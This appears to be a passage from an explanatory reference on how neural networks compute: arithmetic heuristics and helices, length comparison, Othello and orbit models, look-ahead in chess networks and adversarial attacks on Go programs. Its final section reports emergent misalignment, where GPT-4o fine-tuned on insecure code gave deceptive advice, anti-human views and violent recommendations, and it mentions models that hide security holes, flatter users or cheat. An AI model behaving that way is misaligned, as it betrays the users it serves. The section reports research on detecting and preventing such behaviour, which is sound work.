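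| Type of heuristic | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers or the answer lies in a certain range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | One of the numbers or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits are in certain places | The answer has 6 as its tens digit |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same | 84 − 84, which favours the answer 0 |
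| Several answers (division only) | The answer belongs to a small set | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Several heuristics together can pick out an answer that none of them picks out alone. For 226 − 68, suppose that one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts those ending in 8, and a third boosts those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two heuristics, and of these only 158 fits the third. The neurons' contributions can be added in any order, hence the name "bag of heuristics".

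A program matched neurons to heuristics. For each pairing, it listed the problems to which the heuristic applied and an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active or most strongly supported the correct answer. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the program labelled the neuron with that heuristic. It labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

The researchers then used the labels to predict the effects of switching off neurons. When they switched off all the neurons with a given label, accuracy on the problems the heuristic applied to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They also used the labels alone to choose neurons for each problem separately. Switching these off lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels didn't fit the problem. In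 another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose labels fit the problem brought accuracy close to zero, both at the end of training and at every earlier stage they tested.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the unordered set of heuristics explains most of the models' accuracy. Their experiments do show that the labels predict which neurons matter for which problems. A stricter test would be to replace each neuron's activation with the value its label implies and see whether the model still adds correctly, much as Nanda and colleagues did with their formulas for modular addition.

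The heuristics account does less well at predicting mistakes. The researchers thought the model might fail on problems to which too few heuristics applied, but on average more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. The heuristic neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong. That fits the account but isn't enough to predict which wrong answer the model will give.

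### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which they analysed most closely, got 80.5% of them right.

They found that the models represent a number $a$ by its position on a line and on four circles. The model's state is approximately a fitted matrix multiplied by these nine quantities:

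$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

A point that circles while it moves along a line traces out a helix. The circle with period 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, the circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle with period 100 gives a rough idea of size.

If GPT-J uses this representation, the formula's value should work in place of the model's own state. The researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced its state for the first number with the formula's value for a different number. This raised the score of the correct answer to the new sum by 7.21 on average. Inserting the model's real state for the new number raised it by 8.34, while using a polynomial with as many terms as the formula raised it by only 3.09.

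The model's state at the last position in the text fits the helix for the sum $a+b$. In GPT-J, feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build this helix, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify the method as the Clock that Nanda's team found in small networks, adapted to ordinary decimal numbers.

For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 turns by six tenths and then nine tenths, and ends up at the position for 5. We can give each possible answer $c$ a score on each circle, as in the small networks:

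$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_T \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}\right)$$

| Answer $c$ | 75 | 85 | 90 | 94 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Period 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Period 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Period 100 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 3.31 | 3.81 | −0.05 | 1.12 | 4.00 |

The correct answer, 95, scores highest, but 85 scores much closer to it than 94 does, because 85 and 95 differ only on the slowest circle. By symmetry, 105 also scores 3.81. A model that added this way with a little noise should therefore tend to be wrong by exactly 10. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was usually off by exactly 10, too low in 45.7% of cases and too high in 27.9%.

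Someone adding on paper can also end up 10 short by forgetting to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether this explained GPT-J's errors. The mistake is possible only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and such sums were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among other errors. They concluded that GPT-J goes wrong when it turns the helix into an answer. A slight general bias toward smaller numbers explains why its wrong answers are more often too low.

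The researchers also suggest a reason training would produce circles. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers very well, with only small deviations. But when they added numbers by their positions along that line, the deviations made most of the answers wrong. For sums below 100, this method got less than 20% right, while GPT-J gets over 80%.

The evidence has two important gaps. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, so they only suppose that it uses the trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also fits Llama3.1-8B less well, though that model got 98% of the sums right, and they think it probably uses a modified method.

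### Two paths to 95

The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin also traced how it adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph contained two parallel paths. One path works with approximate sizes. It includes a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which strengthens a feature for sums near 92. The other path works with last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 strengthens a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they favour 95. (Asked how it got the answer, Haiku instead described carrying the 1.)

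The approximate path doesn't have to be very accurate. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate of "88 to 97" is enough to identify 95. If the estimate were "82 to 91" instead, the model would answer 85. So this account also predicts errors of exactly 10, as does a bag of range and last-digit heuristics. GPT-J's errors are good evidence against the method taught in schools, but they don't favour the Clock over these alternatives.

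The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, but Haiku also uses it in text that isn't written as a sum. In one example, Haiku had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1995, and the feature for 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. The entry is a common cause in Davies's sense because Haiku uses it in so many kinds of text, although it covers only one pair of digits and may sound like the opposite of a rule.

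### One process or three?

Much of the disagreement is about how finely to describe the process. Consider a neuron that is active when the answer ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit-pattern heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as responding to the circle with period 10. A neuron for a remainder after division by 5 responds to the circle with period 5, and a neuron for a range of answers looks much like the crest of a wave with a long period. The heuristics also combine much as the circles do in modular addition, where each circle only narrows down the answer and several together identify it.

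However, some of the heuristics don't fit the helix. Llama3-8B has a subtraction neuron that is active when the answer is a multiple of 8, and none of the helix's four circles represents that property. Nikankin and colleagues consider trigonometric features only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods that work together, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

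The rival explanations still differ on whether the model forms a single representation of the sum. If the later neurons all read the answer from one representation, replacing it should change all their contributions together. If each neuron instead detects its own pattern in the two original numbers, there is no shared representation to replace. In GPT-J, the evidence favours a shared representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the state at the last position with the helix for a sum. At some layers, the helix, which has nine quantities, carried over the model's answer better than a general-purpose summary with 27 quantities.

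But nobody has shown how GPT-J builds that representation, and a bag of heuristics might do it. GPT-J would then compute its answers by heuristics and read them off by a rule. For the Llama models, where the helix fits less well and the heuristics found are more varied, the bag of heuristics is currently the better-supported explanation.

All of this concerns models that read a two- or three-digit number as a single token. People add long numbers by splitting them into digits, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

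### 110 cm or 1.2 m

The comparison of lengths from the start of this reference allows a more direct comparison of rules and heuristics, because Sasaki and colleagues tested several accounts on the same answers. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral difference of 1.96 favours 110 cm and the unit difference of −2 favours 1.2 m. Their sum is the margin of −0.04, which slightly favours 1.2 m.

If a model weighs the two cues separately, a small error in the weights can give the wrong answer in such close cases, as in the made-up network with a weight of 0.98. Qwen3-4B-Base, one of Alibaba's smaller models, chose correctly in 75% to 79% of cases when the margin was within 0.2 of zero, and in all cases when it was between 1 and 2 in either direction.

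That decline doesn't settle the matter, since a model that converted lengths imprecisely would also struggle with close cases. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer. They measured preference as the average log-probability of the tokens in the left-hand length minus the same average for the right-hand length. They fitted simple weighted sums to 20,000 comparisons, each using a different set of quantities, and tested them on 5,000 others. The measure of success was

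$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{average})^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths.

| Quantities used to predict the preference | All comparisons | Margin within 0.2 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
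| The two lengths on a shared scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Size of the numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

Every account does fairly well across all comparisons, because most are easy and a much longer length usually has the larger unit, the larger numeral or both. The close cases distinguish the accounts. The metric units in the experiment differ by at least a factor of ten, so when two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the larger numeral must go with the smaller unit. In these cases the unit and numeral cues always conflict, and the size of the margin is no longer a proxy for them.

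The contrast between 0.022 and 0.763 makes the case against conversion look stronger than it is. If a model followed the correct rule perfectly and always preferred the longer length by the same amount, its preference would jump as the margin crossed zero, and a straight line fits a jump badly. With margins spread evenly from −6 to 6, the best straight line would get an $R^2$ of 0.75 overall and about 0.05 within 0.2 of zero. Those figures are close to 0.690 and 0.022, so we would expect the margin to score poorly near zero even for a perfect converter.

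Some of the 0.763 may be misleading too. When both lengths have the same unit, as with 1.3 m and 1.2 m, knowing which numeral is larger is enough to get the right answer, so that cue would also predict the preferences of a model that converted units perfectly.

Sasaki and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using a small neural network to make the predictions, since it can fit a jump. On the close cases, the network reached an $R^2$ of 0.356 when given only the correct margin and did about as well with the two lengths on a shared scale, but it reached 0.736 with the numeral and unit differences. If Qwen converted units perfectly, the margin alone should have been enough to bring $R^2$ close to 1. Qwen's preferences therefore depend on something about the numerals and units that the correct margin leaves out.

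The result shows that the margin isn't the whole explanation, but the model may still compute it. The numeral and unit differences add up to the margin, so a network that has both also has the margin.

### Swapping the differences

To test whether Qwen uses the two differences internally, the researchers used a kind of interchange intervention. A training procedure searched the model's activations for one part that behaved like the numeral difference and another like the unit difference. The researchers then replaced the first part with its value from one question and the second with its value from another, and checked whether the model gave the answer the two new differences implied. They ran the same search for the two lengths expressed on a shared scale.

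When the questions were matched across the accounts, the model gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time for the numeral and unit differences and 80.8% for the converted lengths. Two controls, one with the parts swapped around and one with randomly chosen parts, gave 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The interventions worked best at the end of the second unit, the first point at which all the necessary information is available.

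The two differences do better, but 80.8% is far above chance, so the activations also contain something that works much like converted lengths. The experiment also does not show that the model uses heuristics. The researchers computed the predicted answer by adding the numeral difference to the unit difference and checking the sign of the total. This is the correct comparison, grouped to avoid conversion, so a model that did exactly this would never make a mistake. The interventions are therefore evidence that the model treats numerals and units separately, but the only evidence that it treats them crudely comes from the predictions of its preferences.

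Sasaki and colleagues compared a limited set of accounts, and they say that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism or rule out exact computation, which could exist alongside heuristics in the same model. Their findings concern answers that a model gives immediately. When they let a version of Qwen reason in writing, it often converted the units explicitly. Asked to compare 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, for example, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose correctly.

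### Boards and orbits

The same dispute arises over whether a network has a model of the domain its training data come from. Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Networks trained only on lists of Othello moves learn to predict legal next moves, and researchers found that probes could recover the contents of the board from a network's activations. This suggests a rule-like process in which the network works out the board and then finds the legal moves. In 2024, another group examined such a network and described it as a bag of heuristics.

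A probe can't show whether the network uses the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried a different test. A network that organises what it learns around boards should also do so when it learns something new. The researchers assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network further on a small number of examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so they checked whether the network gave such sequences the same label. They also checked whether it treated different boards differently.

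Training on Othello gave a transformer no advantage in this test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never seen Othello before the labelling task scored 0.708 and 0.843.

The trained networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers trained one to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This makes sense because pre-training rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, and two boards with the same legal moves require the same predictions.

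The results from the probes and from this test may both be correct. A network could represent the board while predicting moves, yet generalise from new examples using something closer to its output. Vafa and colleagues measure how a network responds to further training. This is a disposition, and it doesn't directly reveal the steps the network took before that training.

Their best-known experiment applies the idea to physics. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets, which it did with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the squared distance:

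$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The formulas that Vafa and colleagues recovered from the transformer looked nothing like Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. The researchers infer that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a single law.

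But the comparison isn't quite fair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, while its path around a much heavier star hardly does. The transformer received only positions, which carry very little information about the planets' masses, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly. A strange formula could partly result from fitting predictions that were bound to be poor. A fairer test would be to predict the planet's acceleration, which doesn't depend on its own mass.

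Later researchers have mostly asked why the transformer failed. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the negative result but describes its cause as unclear. Not all neural networks fail this way, since Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law in 2023 from a different type of network after modifying its design.

### When "heuristics" is a testable claim

A bag of heuristics can match any behaviour if it is large enough. There are 90,601 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 300, and a bag with a separate neuron for each would be a lookup table. Nikankin and colleagues studied only 3,200 neurons for addition, so their account compresses the model's behaviour, though much less than a rule would.

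The bag-of-heuristics account becomes harder to test if neurons can be added to the bag after the experiment. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the important neurons that their program failed to label. They suggested that these neurons might also belong to the bag, depending on whether people can understand what the neurons respond to. But if every important neuron counts as a heuristic, even those nobody can describe, no experiment could show that a model lacks a bag of heuristics.

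The simplest account of the length comparisons is easier to refute, because it predicts preferences from only two cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. It failed when Sasaki and colleagues mixed metric and imperial lengths. On close cases, the two cues gave an $R^2$ of −0.060, which is worse than guessing the average. One likely reason is that some of these units are nearly equal, such as a yard and a metre, so knowing which is larger helps little. Cues that also reflected the rough size of each difference reached 0.303. The simplest account is therefore wrong as a general account of how Qwen compares lengths.

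Evidence against one rule also isn't enough to show that a network uses heuristics. Kepler's geometric rules predict planetary positions accurately without involving force, so a network that had learned similar rules could have failed the test for Newton's law just as badly. The odd formulas describe the tested network's answers to a task it had only just learned, and they don't show how it predicts a planet's next position. Vafa and colleagues name no cues that would explain these predictions, so calling them heuristic adds little to the observation that the network doesn't seem to use Newton's law.

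## Skill and look-ahead in game-playing networks

Board games are a good place to test the skill frame because researchers can measure a player's strength, and because the main alternative to skill, searching through possible future moves, is a well-defined procedure.

### Recognising a move or calculating it

Chess players usually express strength as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

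$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, combines a neural network with explicit search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these to explore promising lines of play, and the program normally plays the move it explored most. Training adjusts the network to predict the results of the search. If 80% of the search's visits go to a knight move, for example, the network learns to give that move a probability of about 80%.

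Training rewards the network for reaching the same conclusion as the search, however it gets there. Researchers can switch off the search and let the network choose a move in a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with a network from Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. Without search, the network was rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

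A game-playing network might choose its moves by recognising good ones, much as Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that for a chess master "the right move just pops into his head". Or it might work out some of the consequences of a move within its layers. The two accounts make different predictions.

| Test | Recognition only | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Read the activations | They describe the current position | They also contain specific later moves |
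| Disrupt what the network stores about a later move | No special effect | The choice of the current move changes |
| Allow more computation before a move, where the design permits it | Little benefit | Better moves |

A network could also choose most of its moves by recognition and look ahead only in difficult positions. Evidence of look-ahead in some positions therefore wouldn't show that the network always uses it.

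### What AlphaZero learned, and when

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. They treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 or 0 for "has both bishops" or a score for "king safety". They took some of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe for each layer at each stage of training they examined, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

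The probes recovered many concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps. Later in training, accuracy rose quickly across the network's early layers and typically levelled off by the tenth of its 20 layers.

The researchers also used concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space were the first to matter, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility had no detectable influence until after 8,000 steps, and their influence grew substantially only from about 32,000.

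Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, judged games between different versions of the network before he saw these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of what pieces were worth, and it lost all 100 games against the version from step 32,000. He thought later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

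A skill account leads us to expect this kind of gradual improvement through experience. But probes can't show whether the network uses these concepts or something else that usually occurs with them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the longer version of the study, explains that this is hard to test by changing the position, because changing one concept can also change another. For example, if a queen under attack is shielding its king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

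Human concepts may also describe a network's early computation better than its final choice. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, with 270 million parameters, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They found that early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may no longer represent these concepts, or may represent them in a form that the tests could not detect.

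Probes of AlphaZero had already given a hint of look-ahead. They could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and did so more accurately in later layers. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents some direct consequences of the opponent's possible moves.

### Teaching grandmasters by example

People might be able to learn a network's skill from examples even if nobody can put it into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero had and humans lacked. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

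They began with a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse one that it rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers $v$, with as few large entries as possible, that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and rejected lines. A list that satisfies this condition might represent a goal of AlphaZero's play over several moves.

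Many such lists would be useless or already familiar to humans, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

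The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, including the lines it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work.

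| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is weak. Of the 13 concepts, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

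The design also leaves open what the grandmasters learned. They may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to rule it out. The researchers did make this comparison with the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when trained on examples of a concept than on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

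The study therefore somewhat supports the idea that people can pass on a skill through examples without stating a rule. It doesn't show that AlphaZero's network only recognises positions, because the method relied on search to find the lines of play, and the grandmasters saw the calculated moves.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the Leela network, on its own, looks ahead. Unlike the Othello networks, which receive only a list of moves, Leela receives the board, with each of the 64 squares as a separate token. The researchers guessed that it would store information about a future move on the squares involved in that move.

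The researchers kept about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning move and that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

To see whether the third move affected Leela's choice of the first, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations on one square with those from the changed board. They measured the effect by the log odds of the correct move, where $p$ is its probability:

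$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

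One attention head often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. When the researchers set the single number controlling this transfer to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They also trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, and it was right 92% of the time. A similar probe on an untrained copy of Leela was right 15% of the time.

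Another experiment is harder to explain as pattern recognition than the importance of h4, which might matter only because it belongs to a familiar mating pattern. Leela has attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, such as rooks or knights. The researchers took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where that piece would land. In the rook example, this should prevent Leela from taking into account what a rook could do from h4, where there is no rook yet. The log odds of Leela's top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

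This is strong evidence that Leela uses some look-ahead in difficult tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require it, and they don't know the full algorithm. They also didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play, as a search would.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested Leela on 609 puzzles that had alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led Leela to choose the other, so it seems to consider more than one line. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and weaker signs to the seventh.

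The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other kinds of puzzle. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's moves, disrupting that square had no significant direct effect, although probes could find some information about the reply. A conventional search has to consider the opponent's replies, so Leela may be doing something more limited.

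### When the right move loses

Look-ahead can find the right move without determining what the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations at each layer, which gives the move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. They then played the layers against each other in a tournament.

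| Moves taken from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| The full network | 2268 |

Playing strength rises from layer to layer, but the network's ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to its final ranking until the last few layers. In one puzzle, it first ranked captures highest, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the winning knight sacrifice.

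In other puzzles, an intermediate layer selected the winning move but the full network selected a different one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the tests for look-ahead on them. The results were similar to those for solved puzzles, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Leela still represented the later moves of the winning line, and these representations still influenced the probability it gave to the winning move.

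The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. The researchers suspected that the late layers favoured safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these rare positions. When they steered the network away from safe play, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, so a push towards aggression is often enough to restore the right move. But because most of the right moves were aggressive, such a push might have helped regardless of why the network had originally rejected them.

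In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. An explanation of the mistake therefore needs both the look-ahead that found the right move and the tendency that overrode it, because someone who knew only about the look-ahead would expect Leela to play the right move.

### Planning in Sokoban

Leela learned from the results of a search, so its look-ahead doesn't show whether networks that weren't trained to imitate a search also look ahead. Sokoban, a puzzle game, provides a comparison. The player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

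*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent called DRC. The agent is model-free, meaning that it learned from rewards without a built-in way to simulate the consequences of its actions. The researchers used probes to look for concepts useful for planning, and examined how plans formed in the agent's activations. They then intervened on those plans and found that this changed the agent's behaviour.

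The agent's method strongly resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once, extending several parts of a plan in parallel. The agent began to form plans at the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computing time. This is hard to explain if the agent only recognises the right action, because extra time would then help it little. Sandmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues as evidence of planning in Sokoban.

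### Beating superhuman Go programs

Networks can also fail in unexpected ways despite their general strength. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that combines a network with search. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any human.

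The adversarial policies trained against KataGo won by leading it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and consistently win without a computer's help.

According to the Elo formula, a player who scores 97% against an opponent should be about 600 points stronger. But the programs that attack KataGo aren't better than it at Go in general. A single rating summarizes skill well only if players who do well against some opponents also tend to do well against others, which isn't true of these programs.

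Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo against the attack didn't remove the central weakness, although a skill account might lead one to expect that more practice on the relevant cases would. KataGo's search didn't prevent the blunders either. The search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, so it can fail if those judgements are wrong.

KataGo plays ordinary games of Go better than any human, so it seems too strong to conclude that it was never really skilled. It makes more sense to say that it is skilled over a certain range of positions and opponents. A statement about its skill then has to specify that range, and its record in ordinary games gave little indication of where the range ended.

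### Does skill explain a move?

Saying that a network found a good move because it is skilled at chess can be an empty explanation, since it only names the ability we wanted to explain. A medical student in a play by Molière gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to put people to sleep.

McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero on a well-known chess opening in which Black can reply by moving a knight to f6 or a pawn to a6. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. All four came from the same training method, so skill cannot explain why one network gave the knight move a higher probability. The explanation would have to refer to something that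 differed between the runs.

Defenders of the skill frame can reply that it is more than a label, because it implies that success should come in degrees and depend on which cases the network has learned from. The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero supports this. Training on examples of a concept improved the network's choices in new positions of the same kind faster than training on random positions did.

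As with the legendary tank detector, it is hard to say which cases count as similar. Saying after KataGo has lost that the positions must have been unlike those in its training explains little, unless the same measure of similarity would also identify other positions where KataGo goes wrong.

A skill account can therefore explain why a network does better on some kinds of position than on others, but it rarely explains a particular move. Look-ahead better explains Leela's tactical moves, because disrupting a specific later move changes how strongly the network favours the current one. This evidence also counts against the view that Leela plays by recognition alone. The stronger claim, that no compact procedure underlies Leela's play, remains open. Nobody has written down such a procedure, and the parts researchers have found work differently in different kinds of position.

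## Dispositions revealed by changing the training

Language models have dispositions that have little to do with skill. A model may flatter its users, refuse dangerous requests, or cheat when it gets stuck. Explaining an output by a disposition is like saying that a glass broke because it was fragile and someone dropped it. We name a response and the conditions that trigger it, and claim that those conditions held in this case.

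### Are such explanations empty?

Molière ridiculed this kind of explanation through a medical student who says that opium causes sleep because it has a power to cause sleep. If our only evidence for this power is that opium put a patient to sleep, citing it tells us little more than that the sleep was no coincidence.

Describing a model's disposition is more informative when the description predicts behaviour in situations unlike those we inferred it from. Suppose a model hides a security hole in a program it writes for a user. If we say that it is disposed to write insecure code, we can predict only more insecure code. If we say that it is disposed to harm the people it works for, we should also expect bad medical advice, and sound advice would be evidence against our description. We also have to choose the description before we see the new answers, because we can always find a disposition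 that fits answers we already have.

Researchers test such predictions by fine-tuning (further training) identical copies of a model on datasets that differ in one respect. They then compare the copies in situations that the data did not cover.

### Insecure code

For a different project in 2025, Jan Betley trained a model to write insecure code. He happened to ask it about its alignment, which roughly means whether its goals fit those of the people it serves, and the model described itself as misaligned (Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026).

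Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security holes and asked it questions unrelated to programming. The model often expressed anti-human views, recommended violence or gave deceptive advice. A control copy trained on secure code never did. Betley and colleagues first reported a rate of about 20% for such answers from GPT-4o, while Beckmann and Butlin put it at 50%. The rate varies with the model and the questions. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. Other narrow training can produce it too, as when a model that learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes all the files in a folder later chose Hitler as a dinner guest.

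Another control kept the insecure code but changed the training prompts to ask for it explicitly. The model did not become broadly misaligned, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). This technique, called inoculation prompting, lets developers train on undesirable outputs with less risk of causing broad misalignment.

The effect depends on whether providing the code betrays the person who asked for it. The two controls show that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect, and neither is learning to produce insecure code.

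### The persona selection model

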